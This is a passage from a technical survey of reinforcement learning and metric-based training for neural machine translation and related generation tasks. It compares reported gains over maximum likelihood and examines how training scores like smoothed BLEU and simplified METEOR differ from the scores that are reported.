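Some methods assign credit to individual words or steps within an output. Rennie and colleagues tried a separate baseline for each word, computed with a learned roll-out that completes the sentence greedily from the words before it. Subtracting this baseline from the sampled output's score leaves only the effect of the choices from that word on. In captioning, they found no significant gain over the single greedy baseline. In their translation experiments, Choshen and colleagues estimated a token's reward by sampling several endings and averaging their BLEU, as VinePPO does with rewards in mathematical reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for reasoning that needs less computation, in which a trained model scores each step of an answer. A token's advantage is then the sum of the standardised scores of the steps that end at or after it.

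These designs assign values only to the tokens the model chose. With SEARNN's reference policy, training can also identify a different token that leads to a good output, even when the model could not yet complete that output. With sampling alone, this information is unavailable until the model generates such an output itself.

### Hybrids

Some methods combine the reference, the score and the model's own search in other ways. Wiseman and Rush train the model on the mistakes it makes during beam search. They remove the softmax, so that the model gives a partial sequence an unrestricted score $f$ instead of a probability, which also avoids label bias. At each step $t$, training compares the reference prefix $y_{1:t}$ with the lowest-ranked of the $K$ sequences on the beam, $\hat y_{1:t}^{(K)}$:

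$$L = \sum_{t} \Delta\big(\hat y_{1:t}^{(K)}\big)\, \Big[1 - f(y_{1:t}) + f\big(\hat y_{1:t}^{(K)}\big)\Big].$$

The factor $\Delta$ is zero if the reference prefix leads by at least 1. Otherwise it can be a constant, or one minus the sentence-level BLEU of the wrong prefix, which makes worse mistakes count more. After a violation, the search restarts from the reference prefix. If "the old man sold" falls behind, for example, the next beam contains only continuations of "the old man sold". At the last word, the reference must outscore every other sequence on the beam.

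This method gives feedback at the position where the search went wrong, and it needs no reference policy because it never has to complete a flawed prefix. But the model gets little training in recovering from mistakes. Training also failed when it started from random parameters, so the model needed likelihood training first. With a beam of six, training processed 1,458 tokens per second, compared with 13,038 for maximum likelihood. Using BLEU for $\Delta$ instead of a constant added only 0.15 to 0.26 BLEU points on development data, so most of the benefit came from training on search errors rather than from the metric.

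Welleck and Cho (2020), in *MLE-Guided Parameter Search for Task Loss Minimization in Neural Sequence Modeling*, sample changes to the parameters instead of outputs. For each batch they draw four candidate updates. Each has an even chance of being a small random change or the maximum likelihood gradient plus noise. They apply each candidate, decode the whole batch and measure the average loss. The final update is a weighted average, in which candidate $\delta$ has a weight proportional to

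$$\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,(C(\theta) - C(\theta + \delta))\big)}{q(\delta)},$$

where $C$ is the batch loss and $q$ the probability density of drawing $\delta$. Candidates that reduce the loss more thus count for more. The decoder in training can be the same as at test time, and each candidate's loss averages over many sentences, which makes it less noisy than the score of one output. But the method gives no credit to individual tokens or even to individual outputs.

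Parameter search can train a translation model from scratch, and fine-tuning with it gave gains similar to those of minimum risk training. Welleck and Cho also used it to continue Wikipedia passages, with a loss that was low when a fixed language model assigned the continuation a high probability. This loss favors short texts. REINFORCE reached a lower loss than parameter search, but its continuations averaged 3.8 tokens, compared with 22.8 for parameter search and 108 for the human originals.

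*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang and colleagues) applies the roll-in and roll-out of LOLS to language models. A fixed guide model replaces the reference policy, so completing an output no longer requires knowing the answer. The guide was the model after ordinary supervised training, and it performed worse than the models trained with its help. Standard PPO uses the model being trained for both roll-in and roll-out. The variant PPO++ starts some outputs with a prefix from the guide, which exposes the model to positions it might not reach alone. In AggreVaTeD, the guide finishes the outputs. D²LOLS, the two-phase method mentioned earlier, runs AggreVaTeD first and then PPO++.

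| Method | Film reviews: sentiment score | Sentences from given words: CIDEr-D | Summaries: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.55 | 14.32 | 5.68 |
| PPO | 0.97 | 16.91 | 6.01 |
| PPO++ | 0.97 | 16.94 | 6.11 |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.95 | 16.90 | 5.93 |
| D²LOLS | 0.97 | 16.96 | – |

Nearly all the improvement over supervised training comes from reinforcement learning itself. The CIDEr-D differences among the four methods are again within the noise, and the summarisation results come from a single run. The clearest sign that the combination matters is in the film reviews, where perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the reference texts, had a standard deviation across three runs of 16.7 for the paper's version of LOLS and 2.4 for D²LOLS.

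## How large the gains over maximum likelihood are, and what causes them

In the papers that introduced them, most of the methods described so far beat maximum likelihood on the metric they were designed to optimize. The improvements range from a few tenths of a BLEU point to more than seven points. Much of this spread comes from how strong the baselines were, and part of the improvement may have little to do with the training metric.

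### SEARNN, dropout and overfitting

SEARNN's results are clearest on its two small tasks. In handwriting recognition, Leblond and colleagues cut the share of wrong characters from 2.8% to 1.0%. In spelling correction, the error rate fell from 19.3% to 17.7% with 30% of the characters corrupted, and from 41.9% to 37.1% with 50% corrupted. Actor-critic training on the same data reached 18.7% and 37.4%, which is 1.0 and 0.3 percentage points worse than SEARNN.

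The translation experiments used German-English data from the IWSLT 2014 evaluation campaign, about 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. Each model was trained with and without dropout, a standard method that switches off random parts of the network at each training step to reduce overfitting. An overfitted model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

| BLEU | Without dropout | With dropout |
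|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 24.8 | 27.4 |
| SEARNN | 26.8 | 28.2 |

Dropout alone added 2.6 points and SEARNN alone added 2.0, so the maximum likelihood model with dropout beat SEARNN without it. Dropout takes almost no extra computation, whereas SEARNN needs hundreds of roll-outs per sentence. The combination would have reached 29.4 if the two gains had added up, but it reached 28.2, so SEARNN's gain fell from 2.0 points to 0.8 once the baseline had dropout. That 0.8 comes from one run of each model. Dai and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.20 between random seeds in German-English translation, and if the noise here is similar, a difference of 0.8 is still unlikely to be due to chance.

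This overlap suggests that SEARNN works partly as a regulariser, a technique that limits overfitting. Bahdanau and colleagues saw the same effect in their learning curves, where methods that train on the model's own outputs made better progress on held-out sentences but slower or even negative progress on the training sentences. They suggest that the sampled outputs make the training data more varied. This cannot fully explain the effect in SEARNN, because its translation model trained only on reference prefixes. Its gain in translation therefore cannot come from practice at continuing its own flawed outputs either. The variety in its training may have come from the random mix of roll-outs, which can change a token's cost from one pass to the next.

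Some of the gain remains even when the model cannot overfit. In their spelling experiments, Bahdanau and colleagues had so much text that they never used an example twice. Actor-critic training combined with a small likelihood term still reduced the character error rate in all four settings, from 17.8% to 16.7% in the easiest and from 40.9% to 36.4% in the hardest. On a translation dataset of more than 12 million English-French pairs, it added 1.5 BLEU points with greedy decoding and 0.4 with beam search. REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline has a noisier gradient. It had done well on the small German-English dataset, but here it scored 30.37 with beam search, below the 30.71 of maximum likelihood. This is consistent with noise helping mainly when data is scarce.

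### One test set, many baselines

Several groups tested their methods on the same German-English data. The table compares each method with the maximum likelihood model from the same experiment, all using greedy decoding.

| Method | Maximum likelihood | After training on BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIXER | 17.7 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| Beam-search optimisation | 22.5 | 23.8 | 1.3 |
| SEARNN | 24.8 | 26.8 | 2.0 |
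| Actor-critic | 25.8 | 27.5 | 1.7 |
| SEARNN with dropout | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |

The final scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines differ by almost ten points and the largest gain is three. MIXER's low score is mostly due to its network, which used a convolutional encoder for the German sentence and a simpler attention mechanism than the others. When Leblond and colleagues gave SEARNN a convolutional encoder, it scored 20.5, about the same as MIXER. They also note that actor-critic training uses twice as many parameters as SEARNN, which may explain part of actor-critic's lead.

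Ranking the methods by their gains is no more reliable. Bahdanau and colleagues reproduced MIXER's set-up and got 19.3 BLEU from maximum likelihood, 1.6 points more than the original baseline. Plain REINFORCE then raised this to 20.9, about the same score as MIXER, but the gain was 1.6 points instead of 3.0. *Towards Neural Phrase-based Machine Translation* (2017) reports 26.2 for a well-tuned maximum likelihood model, more than two points above the final score of beam-search optimisation.

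The gains also depend on the decoder. With beam search at test time, the actor-critic gain shrank from 1.7 points to 1.0, presumably because beam search avoids some of the errors that training had already removed. Beam-search optimisation gained more with a beam of five (2.3 points) than with greedy decoding, as expected, since it trains on the mistakes of beam search.

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, started from a much stronger baseline, a convolutional model that used word pieces instead of whole words and already had dropout. They then applied a form of minimum risk training with 16 candidates per sentence, found by beam search, and kept a likelihood term with a weight of 0.3. They trained every model five times.

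| Training method | BLEU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 31.78 | 0.07 |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 32.23 | 0.10 |
| Minimum risk with label smoothing | 32.84 | 0.08 |

The gain is 1.06 points over plain maximum likelihood but only 0.61 over maximum likelihood with label smoothing. It is several times the variation between runs, so it is real. Four other losses over whole outputs scored between 32.55 and 32.71, so the exact form of the loss made little difference.

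Edunov and colleagues also rebuilt the weaker recurrent baseline from the work on beam-search optimisation, and minimum risk training raised its BLEU from 23.93 to 26.68. That is a gain of 2.75 points, compared with 0.61 for broadly the same method on a strong model.

In their further tests with five candidates, minimum risk training added 0.64 points with the likelihood term and only 0.24 without it. Starting from a model trained without label smoothing also roughly halved the gain, to 0.33. They think label smoothing leaves the model with less extreme probabilities, which makes it a better starting point.

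On an English-French dataset of 35.5 million pairs, training on BLEU raised the score by 0.37 points, from 40.58 to 40.95. Adding self-attention to the network raised the maximum likelihood score by 0.44, to 41.02, and reduced the gain from training on BLEU to 0.20. Further maximum likelihood training on only the dataset's news commentary, which resembled the test set, raised the score from 41.02 to 41.26. Choosing suitable data therefore helped about as much as training on BLEU, and the two together reached 41.47.

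In headline generation, as in translation, the gains are smaller when the starting model is stronger. MIXER raised a weak model's ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 16.2. Edunov and colleagues trained a much stronger model on each of three ROUGE scores in turn, and the score they trained on rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Maximum likelihood models have since scored far higher than all of these on the German-English test. *UniDrop* (2021) reports 34.84 for an ordinary Transformer. *R-Drop* (2021) adds a regulariser that runs each sentence through the network twice under different dropout and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. This regulariser alone gained more than two points across eight small translation tasks. *Bi-SimCut* (2022) lists 37.30 for R-Drop, 38.37 for its own regulariser and 38.61 for BiBERT, which uses a large pretrained model.

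Differences in word segmentation and decoding explain some of the gap from SEARNN's 28.2, but better networks and regularisers have still raised scores on this test by far more than training on BLEU has. Researchers still use the test, with better training and evaluation practices than a decade ago. For example, *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) trains its Transformer with dropout and label smoothing and averages results over five seeds.

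### The seven-point gain in Chinese-English translation

The largest gain comes from the first experiments with minimum risk training. Shen and colleagues trained on sentence-level BLEU and improved Chinese-English translation by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five test sets. The gains in two other language pairs were much smaller.

| Language pair | Training pairs | References per test sentence | Maximum likelihood | Minimum risk | Gain |
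|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English (best case) | 2.56 million | 4 | 33.73 | 40.93 | 7.20 |
| English-French | 12 million | 1 | 29.88 | 31.30 | 1.42 |
| English-German | 4 million | 1 | 16.45 | 18.02 | 1.57 |

Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Chinese-English data has four references per sentence, while the others have one. English is also more distantly related to Chinese than to French or German, so there may be more differences in sentence structure for a sentence-level score to capture.

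The first reason is plausible, because an output can match any of the four references, which raises BLEU for every system and can widen the gaps between them. But it does not seem to explain the whole difference, since the Chinese-English baseline was not much higher than the English-French one, yet the gain was 21% for Chinese-English and 5% for English-French. The second reason is hard to test with three language pairs that also differ in their references and in the amount of training data.

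A weak baseline may also have contributed to the gain. On two of the six Chinese-English sets, including the validation set, the maximum likelihood model scored below Moses, an older statistical translation system. The baseline's BLEU peaked after about 20 hours of training and then dropped sharply, a sign of overfitting. Training it for longer would therefore not have produced the gain, but a stronger regulariser might have produced some of it.

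Bahdanau and colleagues trained an actor-critic model for English-French translation on a dataset similar to the one used for minimum risk training, so the two results can be compared. With beam search, their model improved BLEU by only 0.4 points, from 30.71 to 31.13, less than a third of the gain from minimum risk training. But its final score was within 0.2 points of the minimum risk model's, so the gains differed mostly because the baselines did.

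### The constant-reward experiment

Regularisation is one explanation that does not depend on the training metric, and Choshen and colleagues found evidence for another. They took a German-English Transformer trained with maximum likelihood and continued training it with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward. Its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

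This is surprising, because a constant reward contains no information about quality. With a constant reward, the REINFORCE gradient is zero on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But individual updates are not zero. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Sampling the first token raises its logit by 0.2, and sampling the second lowers the first token's logit by 0.8. The average change is $0.8 \cdot 0.2 - 0.2 \cdot 0.8 = 0$, but four updates in five favour the token that is already more likely. Translation training rarely samples from the same position more than a few times, so at most positions the more likely token will probably gain probability.

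Probability concentrates on the tokens that were already the most probable, a result Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. They measured it with entropy, which is lower when a distribution is more concentrated. Training on BLEU reduced the average entropy of their translation model's predictions from 3.45 to 2.82.

The other part of their explanation is that REINFORCE must sample a token before it can reward it, so it is slow to promote tokens that start out improbable. They simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The correct token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most probable had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After 100,000 updates, the correct token had become the most probable one only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly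 rose even after a million updates, roughly the number used in real training. Minimum risk training had the same difficulty with tokens that started in third place or lower, although it sharpened the distribution much less.

Before reinforcement learning, the real translation model already ranked the correct token first about two thirds of the time. In about half of the remaining cases, the correct token ranked fourth or lower, too low for training to move it to first in practice. After training, more correct tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change below that. Choshen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly reorders a few leading candidates, and that reranking finished translations might be an easier way to do this.

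Their account is incomplete, because if the most probable token merely becomes more probable, greedy decoding still picks it and the output stays the same. Sharper distributions can change the result of beam search, which compares products of probabilities, but otherwise BLEU can improve only if some tokens change rank. Choshen and colleagues saw similar changes in rank under the constant reward, but did not show why they should favour correct tokens. The gain they were explaining was also small, at 0.4 points, though they say it was stable across trials and pretrained models.

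### The reply

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) repeated the test in two situations. In the first, Kiegeland and Kreutzer trained a Transformer on the IWSLT German-English data with maximum likelihood, then continued with reinforcement learning on the same data. In the second, they started with a model trained on a different German-English dataset and used reinforcement learning to adapt it to the TED talks. The table gives averages over three runs with a beam of five. Sharpness is the relative rise in the average probability of the most probable token. Sampling temperatures above 1 make the samples more varied, and temperatures below 1 make them less varied.

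| Further training | Same data: sharpness | Same data: BLEU | New domain: sharpness | New domain: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.12 | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | +1% | 34.13 | +115% | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | +25% | 34.24 | +89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 1.2 | +17% | 34.15 | +79% | 21.58 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 0.8 | +30% | 34.26 | +95% | 23.82 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | +28% | 34.40 | +95% | 24.53 |
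| Minimum risk, 5 samples | +33% | 34.68 | +104% | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on references | – | – | +25% | 29.38 |

The constant reward failed in both situations. It made the translations worse at the learning rate of the other runs, and gained less than 0.1 points at a tenth of that rate. In the new domain, its BLEU equals the starting value in all three runs, presumably because no later version of the model beat the first. Training the model on its own translations, without any reward, sharpened it by 99% but did not improve BLEU either.

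Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that sharpness does not explain the gains. Rescaling the BLEU reward so that some rewards became negative raised BLEU in the new domain from 22.62 to 23.50 while sharpness fell slightly. The table only partly supports this conclusion, because among the runs with a BLEU reward the sharper models usually scored higher, and of those runs minimum risk training had both the highest score and the sharpest model. The better evidence is that a constant reward produced the sharpest model in the new domain but no gain, while supervised training produced the largest gain with the least sharpening. These results suggest that sharpness may accompany improvement but is not enough to cause it.

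They also found that correct tokens could rise from low ranks. Raising the sampling temperature, or subtracting the average reward from each reward, moved more of them out of the lowest-ranked group. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning can promote only tokens already ranked second or third.

They explain the earlier result by arguing that a model has little left to learn from data it has already seen, so a good reward can hardly do better than a useless one. Consistent with this, the gains on the same data were at most 0.6 points with beam search, compared with 4.5 for the best REINFORCE variant and 6.7 for minimum risk training in the new domain. But this does not explain why a constant reward gained 0.4 points in one group's experiments and almost nothing in the other's. The two groups used different pretrained models, datasets and learning rates, and neither varied them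 one at a time.

The constant-reward result does not transfer directly to minimum risk training or GRPO. Both methods subtract the average reward of a set of outputs, so equal rewards give a gradient of exactly zero. Choshen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they subtracted a constant from the reward to make its average zero, and their model stopped improving. Gains from minimum risk training and GRPO therefore require differences between rewards, but not necessarily correct rewards, because randomly shuffled ones would also change the model. Shuffling the rewards would be the equivalent of the constant-reward test for these methods.

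### What a fair comparison needs

These disputes suggest what an experiment must control before it can credit the training metric with a gain:

- The maximum likelihood model needs the same network, the same tuning effort and good regularisation, and its training should continue until it stops improving.
- Data preparation and decoding must be the same for both models, with results for greedy decoding as well as beam search.
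- Several random seeds are necessary, since many of the gains over strong baselines are below half a point.
- One run should use an uninformative reward (constant or shuffled) with its own search for a learning rate.
- If the new method sees additional data, a supervised model should train on that data too.

Edunov and colleagues handled the baseline and random seeds well but did not test an uninformative reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did, and they also trained a supervised model on the new domain, which beat their best reinforcement learning result by 2.3 points. They wanted to know whether a model can learn from scores alone when no reference translations are available, so they were not trying to beat the supervised model. But when references were available, training on them with maximum likelihood worked better.

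A more recent experiment with a language model gave a similar result. Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to translate from English into Xhosa, a language with little available data. They then trained it on a second set of translations for 5,000 steps, using either GRPO or more supervised training. The GRPO rewards included BLEU combined with chrF++, a score that matches sequences of characters as well as words. GRPO raised BLEU by about 1.3 points and soon stopped improving, while supervised training raised it by about 6. GRPO also used three processors instead of one. Xhosa is a hard case for reinforcement learning because a model that lacks the right words will seldom sample them, whereas supervised training provides them in the reference translations.

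*A First-Order Logic-Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (2025) reports that a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, beat supervised training in German-English translation in both directions. The GRPO model stayed stable over five epochs, while the supervised model started getting worse after the first, so the size of the advantage depends on when supervised training stops.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues compared GRPO training, which used no reference translations, with supervised training on translations of the same sentences. The comparison is not matched, because the GRPO reward was not chrF++, the score they reported, but it does show that the relative gains varied by language. After three epochs of each, GRPO had gained 2.9 chrF++ points for Basque and supervised training 2.5. For Arabic, where the original model was already strong, GRPO had gained 0.1 points and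 supervised training 1.3.

Supervised training usually uses human references, while reinforcement learning uses scores, so most comparisons change both the method and the information it receives. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It trains a language model to rewrite sentences so that a translation system translates them better. The supervised version was trained on the highest-reward rewrite among several candidates, so it used the same reward, model and source texts as the reinforcement learning version.

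Reinforcement learning did better on every metric, and the supervised model did worse than no rewriting. The paper's proposed reason is that the best rewrites changed only a few words, so a model can get a low likelihood loss by copying its input, whereas a copy earns no reward in reinforcement learning. This is less of a problem in ordinary translation, where copying the source doesn't help.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports difficulty applying GRPO after supervised training because the model's output distribution was already sharply peaked, with low entropy. Such a model produces nearly identical samples with nearly identical scores, so GRPO has little to compare. In early experiments with BLEU and chrF++ as rewards, the results also depended heavily on the training data. Training on narrow, template-based data improved results on similar text but generalised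 poorly, even though the reward and the test used the same kind of score.

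## When the training score only approximates the reported score

Researchers who train a model on BLEU rarely use the same version of BLEU that they report. Leblond and colleagues, for example, needed to score each sentence separately, but standard BLEU is computed over a whole test set. They therefore trained with a smoothed BLEU for single sentences and reported the standard version, as did Saparina and Osokin. The two versions can rank systems differently, so part of an improvement in the training score can be missing from the reported score.

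### Sentence BLEU and corpus BLEU

Corpus BLEU, the version in most results tables, is not an average of sentence scores. It pools the counts from all the sentences before it computes a precision:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i m_{i,n}}{\sum_i h_{i,n}},$$

where $h_{i,n}$ is the number of $n$-grams in output $i$ and $m_{i,n}$ is the number that match its reference. The lengths in the brevity penalty are totals too. Suppose a test set has two references, "it was very cold outside" and "the old man sold his boat last spring", and each of two systems gets one of them exactly right.

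| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First output | it was very cold outside | it was too cold outside |
| Second output | the old man sold boat his last spring | the old man sold his boat last spring |
| Sentence BLEU, first output | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence BLEU, second output | 0.442 | 1 |
| Average sentence BLEU | 0.721 | 0.500 |
| Average smoothed BLEU (BLEU+1) | 0.773 | 0.726 |
| Corpus BLEU | 0.645 | 0.774 |

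The pooled precisions are 13/13, 8/11, 5/9 and 3/7 for A, and 12/13, 9/11, 6/9 and 5/7 for B. Averaging the sentence scores gives both sentences equal weight, which favours A. In the pooled counts, the longer sentence supplies five of the seven four-word runs, so A's mistake there lowers its score more.

B's first output has four of the five words right but no correct run of three, so its sentence BLEU is zero, the same as for nonsense. A model would learn very little from scores like this, so developers smooth them. A common version, BLEU+1, replaces each precision $m/h$ with $(m+1)/(h+1)$. This raises the output's score from 0 to 0.452, but A still has the higher average.

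### Smoothing and length

Smoothing can also make translations too short, as Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) found in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*. Adding one to both counts in effect assumes an extra matching word in the reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the original reference length. For a six-word output and an eight-word reference, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.717. If the reference length included the extra word, the multiplier would be 0.607. BLEU+1 therefore penalizes missing words too lightly compared with wrong ones.

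Scoring each sentence separately adds to the problem. In corpus BLEU, a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another. Sentence-level BLEU doesn't allow this, so training on it does little to encourage translations longer than the reference, and small shortfalls in length add up over a test set.

Nakov and colleagues tested these explanations on older statistical translation systems, where tuning sets the weights of several component scores. One tuning algorithm, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), learns to rank pairs of candidate translations by BLEU+1. On three tuning sets, its outputs had 95.2%, 95.8% and 98.1% of the reference length. With a BLEU computed over a running collection of sentences instead, the figure was 100.0% on all three. Another algorithm, MIRA, normally uses corpus-level BLEU and produces outputs of about the right length, but with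 BLEU+1 its outputs shrank to between 97.4% and 98.6%. The training score therefore caused much of the shortening, although PRO itself seems to have contributed.

Also adding one to the reference length restores some of the balance. With PRO, this raised corpus BLEU on the test data by 0.04, 0.20 and 0.65 points in the three experiments. However, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) note in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that PRO can also produce pathologically long translations, so the direction of the bias varies.

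Training on BLEU+1 can make neural translation outputs longer. In *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Neubig (2016) trained seven Japanese-English models with maximum likelihood, and their outputs were only 88.5% to 92.1% as long as the references. Minimum risk training on BLEU+1 raised this to between 97.3% and 99.2%. These results are compatible with a bias towards short outputs, because the outputs were much shorter before this training and still slightly shorter than the references after it.

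Part of the gain from minimum risk training may come simply from correcting the output's length. Neubig left the maximum likelihood models unchanged and added a bonus for each word during beam search. For the simplest model, this raised BLEU from 22.9 to 24.7, while minimum risk training without the bonus reached 25.7. In all seven models, the bonus alone gave more than half the improvement of minimum risk training. A comparison that does not correct the baseline's length may therefore credit training on BLEU with an improvement that one decoding setting could have provided.

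### Training on the corpus score

Computing corpus BLEU over the full training set after every update would take far too long. Shen, Liu and Sun (2017), in *Optimizing Non-Decomposable Evaluation Metrics for Neural Machine Translation*, approximated it with the last 100 sentences that training had processed. For the current sentence $s$, they sampled a set $S$ of candidates as in ordinary minimum risk training. They then scored each candidate together with the model's best translations $\hat y$ of the previous 99 sentences:

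$$\tilde R_s = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \Delta(\hat y_{s-99}, \dots, \hat y_{s-1}, y).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the negative corpus BLEU of all 100 translations, and $Q$ gives the candidates' rescaled probabilities. Only the current candidate varies, so the method needs no extra sampling. If the recent translations have been too short, a longer candidate improves the score by reducing the shared brevity penalty.

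On the Chinese-English validation set, BLEU was 30.48 for maximum likelihood, 36.71 for training on sentence BLEU and 38.26 for training on the approximate corpus score. Training on the corpus score also beat training on sentence BLEU by 1.44 points on the combined test sets (39.52 against 38.08) and by 0.70 in English-French translation. It was slightly slower, at 20,000 batches an hour instead of 21,000. Using 1,000 sentences instead of 100 brought no significant improvement.

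The corpus version's advantage in Chinese-English came mainly from inputs of more than 40 words, for which it wrote longer translations, and this fits the explanation based on length. The sentence version had already gained 6.45 points over maximum likelihood, so an imperfect approximation provided most of the benefit. The significance tests accounted for the choice of test sentences but not for variation between training runs, so the 0.70-point difference is less certain than the 1.44-point difference.

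The same idea should work for the costs in learning to search, with the scale adjusted. If the pool has 100 sentences, changing one moves the pooled score only about a hundredth as much as it moves that sentence's own score, so the softmax loss would need a scale parameter roughly 100 times larger to produce equally sharp targets.

A training score that matches corpus BLEU more closely also takes on BLEU's faults. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008) tuned one Arabic-English system for newswire, another for weblogs and a third for a mixture. The specialised systems beat the mixed one by 3.2 BLEU points on newswire and 0.5 on weblogs, but lost by 1.1 points when both halves were scored together. The mixed system's newswire translations were 14% too long and its weblog translations were 13% too short,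 which gave more weight to the easier newswire text while keeping the total length close to the target.

Chiang and colleagues also let a Chinese-English system delete whole sentences. It deleted 8.6% of the words in the test set, but its BLEU of 39.1 was not significantly different from the original system's 39.3. They proposed a stricter brevity penalty that caps each translation's length at that of its reference before adding up the lengths, so that a long translation can't make up for a missing one. Under this penalty, the deleting system scored 34.5 and the original system 36.9. When they tuned the deleting system on the stricter score, it almost entirely stopped deleting sentences.

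### Decoding, references and tokenisation

A model may generate text differently in training than at test time. Leblond and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using greedy decoding for both, although their algorithm also allows beam search in the roll-outs. Minimum risk training usually scores random samples in training and uses beam search at test time. Shen and colleagues used a beam of ten in the original experiments, and Neubig used a beam of five.

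In learning to search, the choice of decoder can change which token has the lowest cost. Suppose the model has written "the old man" and training compares "sold" with "has". After "sold", the model gives "boat" a probability of 0.5 and "his" a probability of 0.4. The best continuation has a probability of 0.6 after "boat" and 0.95 after "his".

| Candidate | Roll-out | Completed sentence | Cost (1 − BLEU) |
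|---|---|---|---|
| sold | Greedy | the old man sold boat his last spring | 0.558 |
| sold | Beam of two | the old man sold his boat last spring | 0 |
| has | Either | the old man has sold his boat last spring | 0.403 |

Greedy roll-outs make "has" the target, although beam search would have produced a perfect translation by continuing from "sold". The costs are correct for greedy decoding but misleading if the system will use beam search.

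Training data usually has one reference per sentence, but some test sets have several. The Chinese-English tests of minimum risk training had four. Against the usual reference, "the elderly man sold his boat last spring" has a BLEU of 0.707. Adding a second reference, "the elderly man sold his boat in the spring", raises the score to 1, because every run of up to four words in the output now occurs in at least one of the references. Training on the first reference alone would discourage "elderly", even though using it would not lower the test score.

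Extra references also raise scores overall. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) gives the example of an English-Finnish system that scores 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. A training score based on one reference is therefore not comparable with a test score based on several. Extra references can also change how long an output must be to avoid the brevity penalty, since some versions of BLEU compare its length with that of the shortest reference and others with that of the reference closest in length.

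Tokenisation determines what counts as a word. Post scored the same German-English output with several common tokenisations, and BLEU ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Across 12 language pairs, the range averaged about one point, which is more than many of the gains from training on BLEU. Post's tool SacreBLEU reduces this problem by applying a standard tokenisation to ordinary text and printing the settings used.

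A standard setting can still be wrong for unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example from glosses, the written labels for signs. SacreBLEU's default tokenisation splits the asterisks off labels such as "GERN1*" and counts them as separate words. One output scores 25.61 with the default tokenisation and 10.18 when the labels stay whole. A model trained on the default score could raise it by producing more asterisks.

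Developers may accept a different tokenisation in training to speed up scoring. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) computes sentence BLEU directly from the model's token IDs, without converting them back to text. For 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens each, this cut the scoring time from 764 to 19 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. But these tokens are often pieces of words, so a single name split into four pieces can count as a four-token match. Filipek recommends the score for training and for comparisons with a fixed tokeniser, but considers it unsuitable for final results.

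A different tokenisation does not necessarily change which system wins. Nakov and colleagues scored their outputs with two tools that split text differently. The scores differed by about a point on the smaller datasets, but the largest gain from correcting the brevity penalty was 0.65 points with one tool and 0.64 with the other. A mismatch matters for training only if it changes how candidates compare. We can't tell how often that happens from Post's figures for a single system.

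### A cheaper stand-in for METEOR

Saparina and Osokin designed a simplified version of METEOR, called sMETEOR, because computing the full score for every roll-out would have taken too long. sMETEOR keeps METEOR's precision, recall and penalty for broken word order, but matches only identical words. The program can align these words as it follows the output, using the same record of matched words as the reference policy.

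The simplified metric, sMETEOR, gives no credit for near matches. If a translation has "boats" where the reference has "boat", full METEOR can match the two words by their stem. With the parameters that Saparina and Osokin chose for translation, and equal weight for all kinds of match, the otherwise perfect sentence would score 0.992. sMETEOR gives it 0.839, the same score as if the model had written "house", so training on sMETEOR cannot teach the model to prefer "boats" to "house".

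Saparina and Osokin do not explain why METEOR's default parameters gave a misleading training signal, but the balance between precision and recall may be part of the reason. The table compares their replacement parameters with those of the recall-heavy 2005 version.

| Output | 2005 parameters | Parameters chosen for translation |
|---|---|---|
| the old man sold his boat last spring last spring | 0.975 | 0.882 |
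| the old man sold his boat | 0.767 | 0.845 |

The 2005 parameters barely penalize repeating two words but heavily penalize leaving two out. A model trained with them could learn to pad its output. The chosen parameters penalize the two errors more evenly.

For code generation, Saparina and Osokin used METEOR's language-independent parameters and reported a version of METEOR that also allowed only exact matches, so the training and reported scores were closer. For translation, they reported the original METEOR, and training on sMETEOR still improved it. Moving the weights away from the defaults apparently made the costs more useful, so the score most similar to the reported one is not always the best to train on.

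### Finding the gap

A developer can detect these mismatches by logging the training score and the reported score on the same held-out outputs. For example, Nakov and colleagues tuned with PRO on two scores and measured corpus BLEU and average unsmoothed sentence BLEU on the test data. The table shows one of their three experiments.

| Score used in tuning | Average sentence BLEU | Corpus BLEU | Length relative to reference |
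|---|---|---|---|
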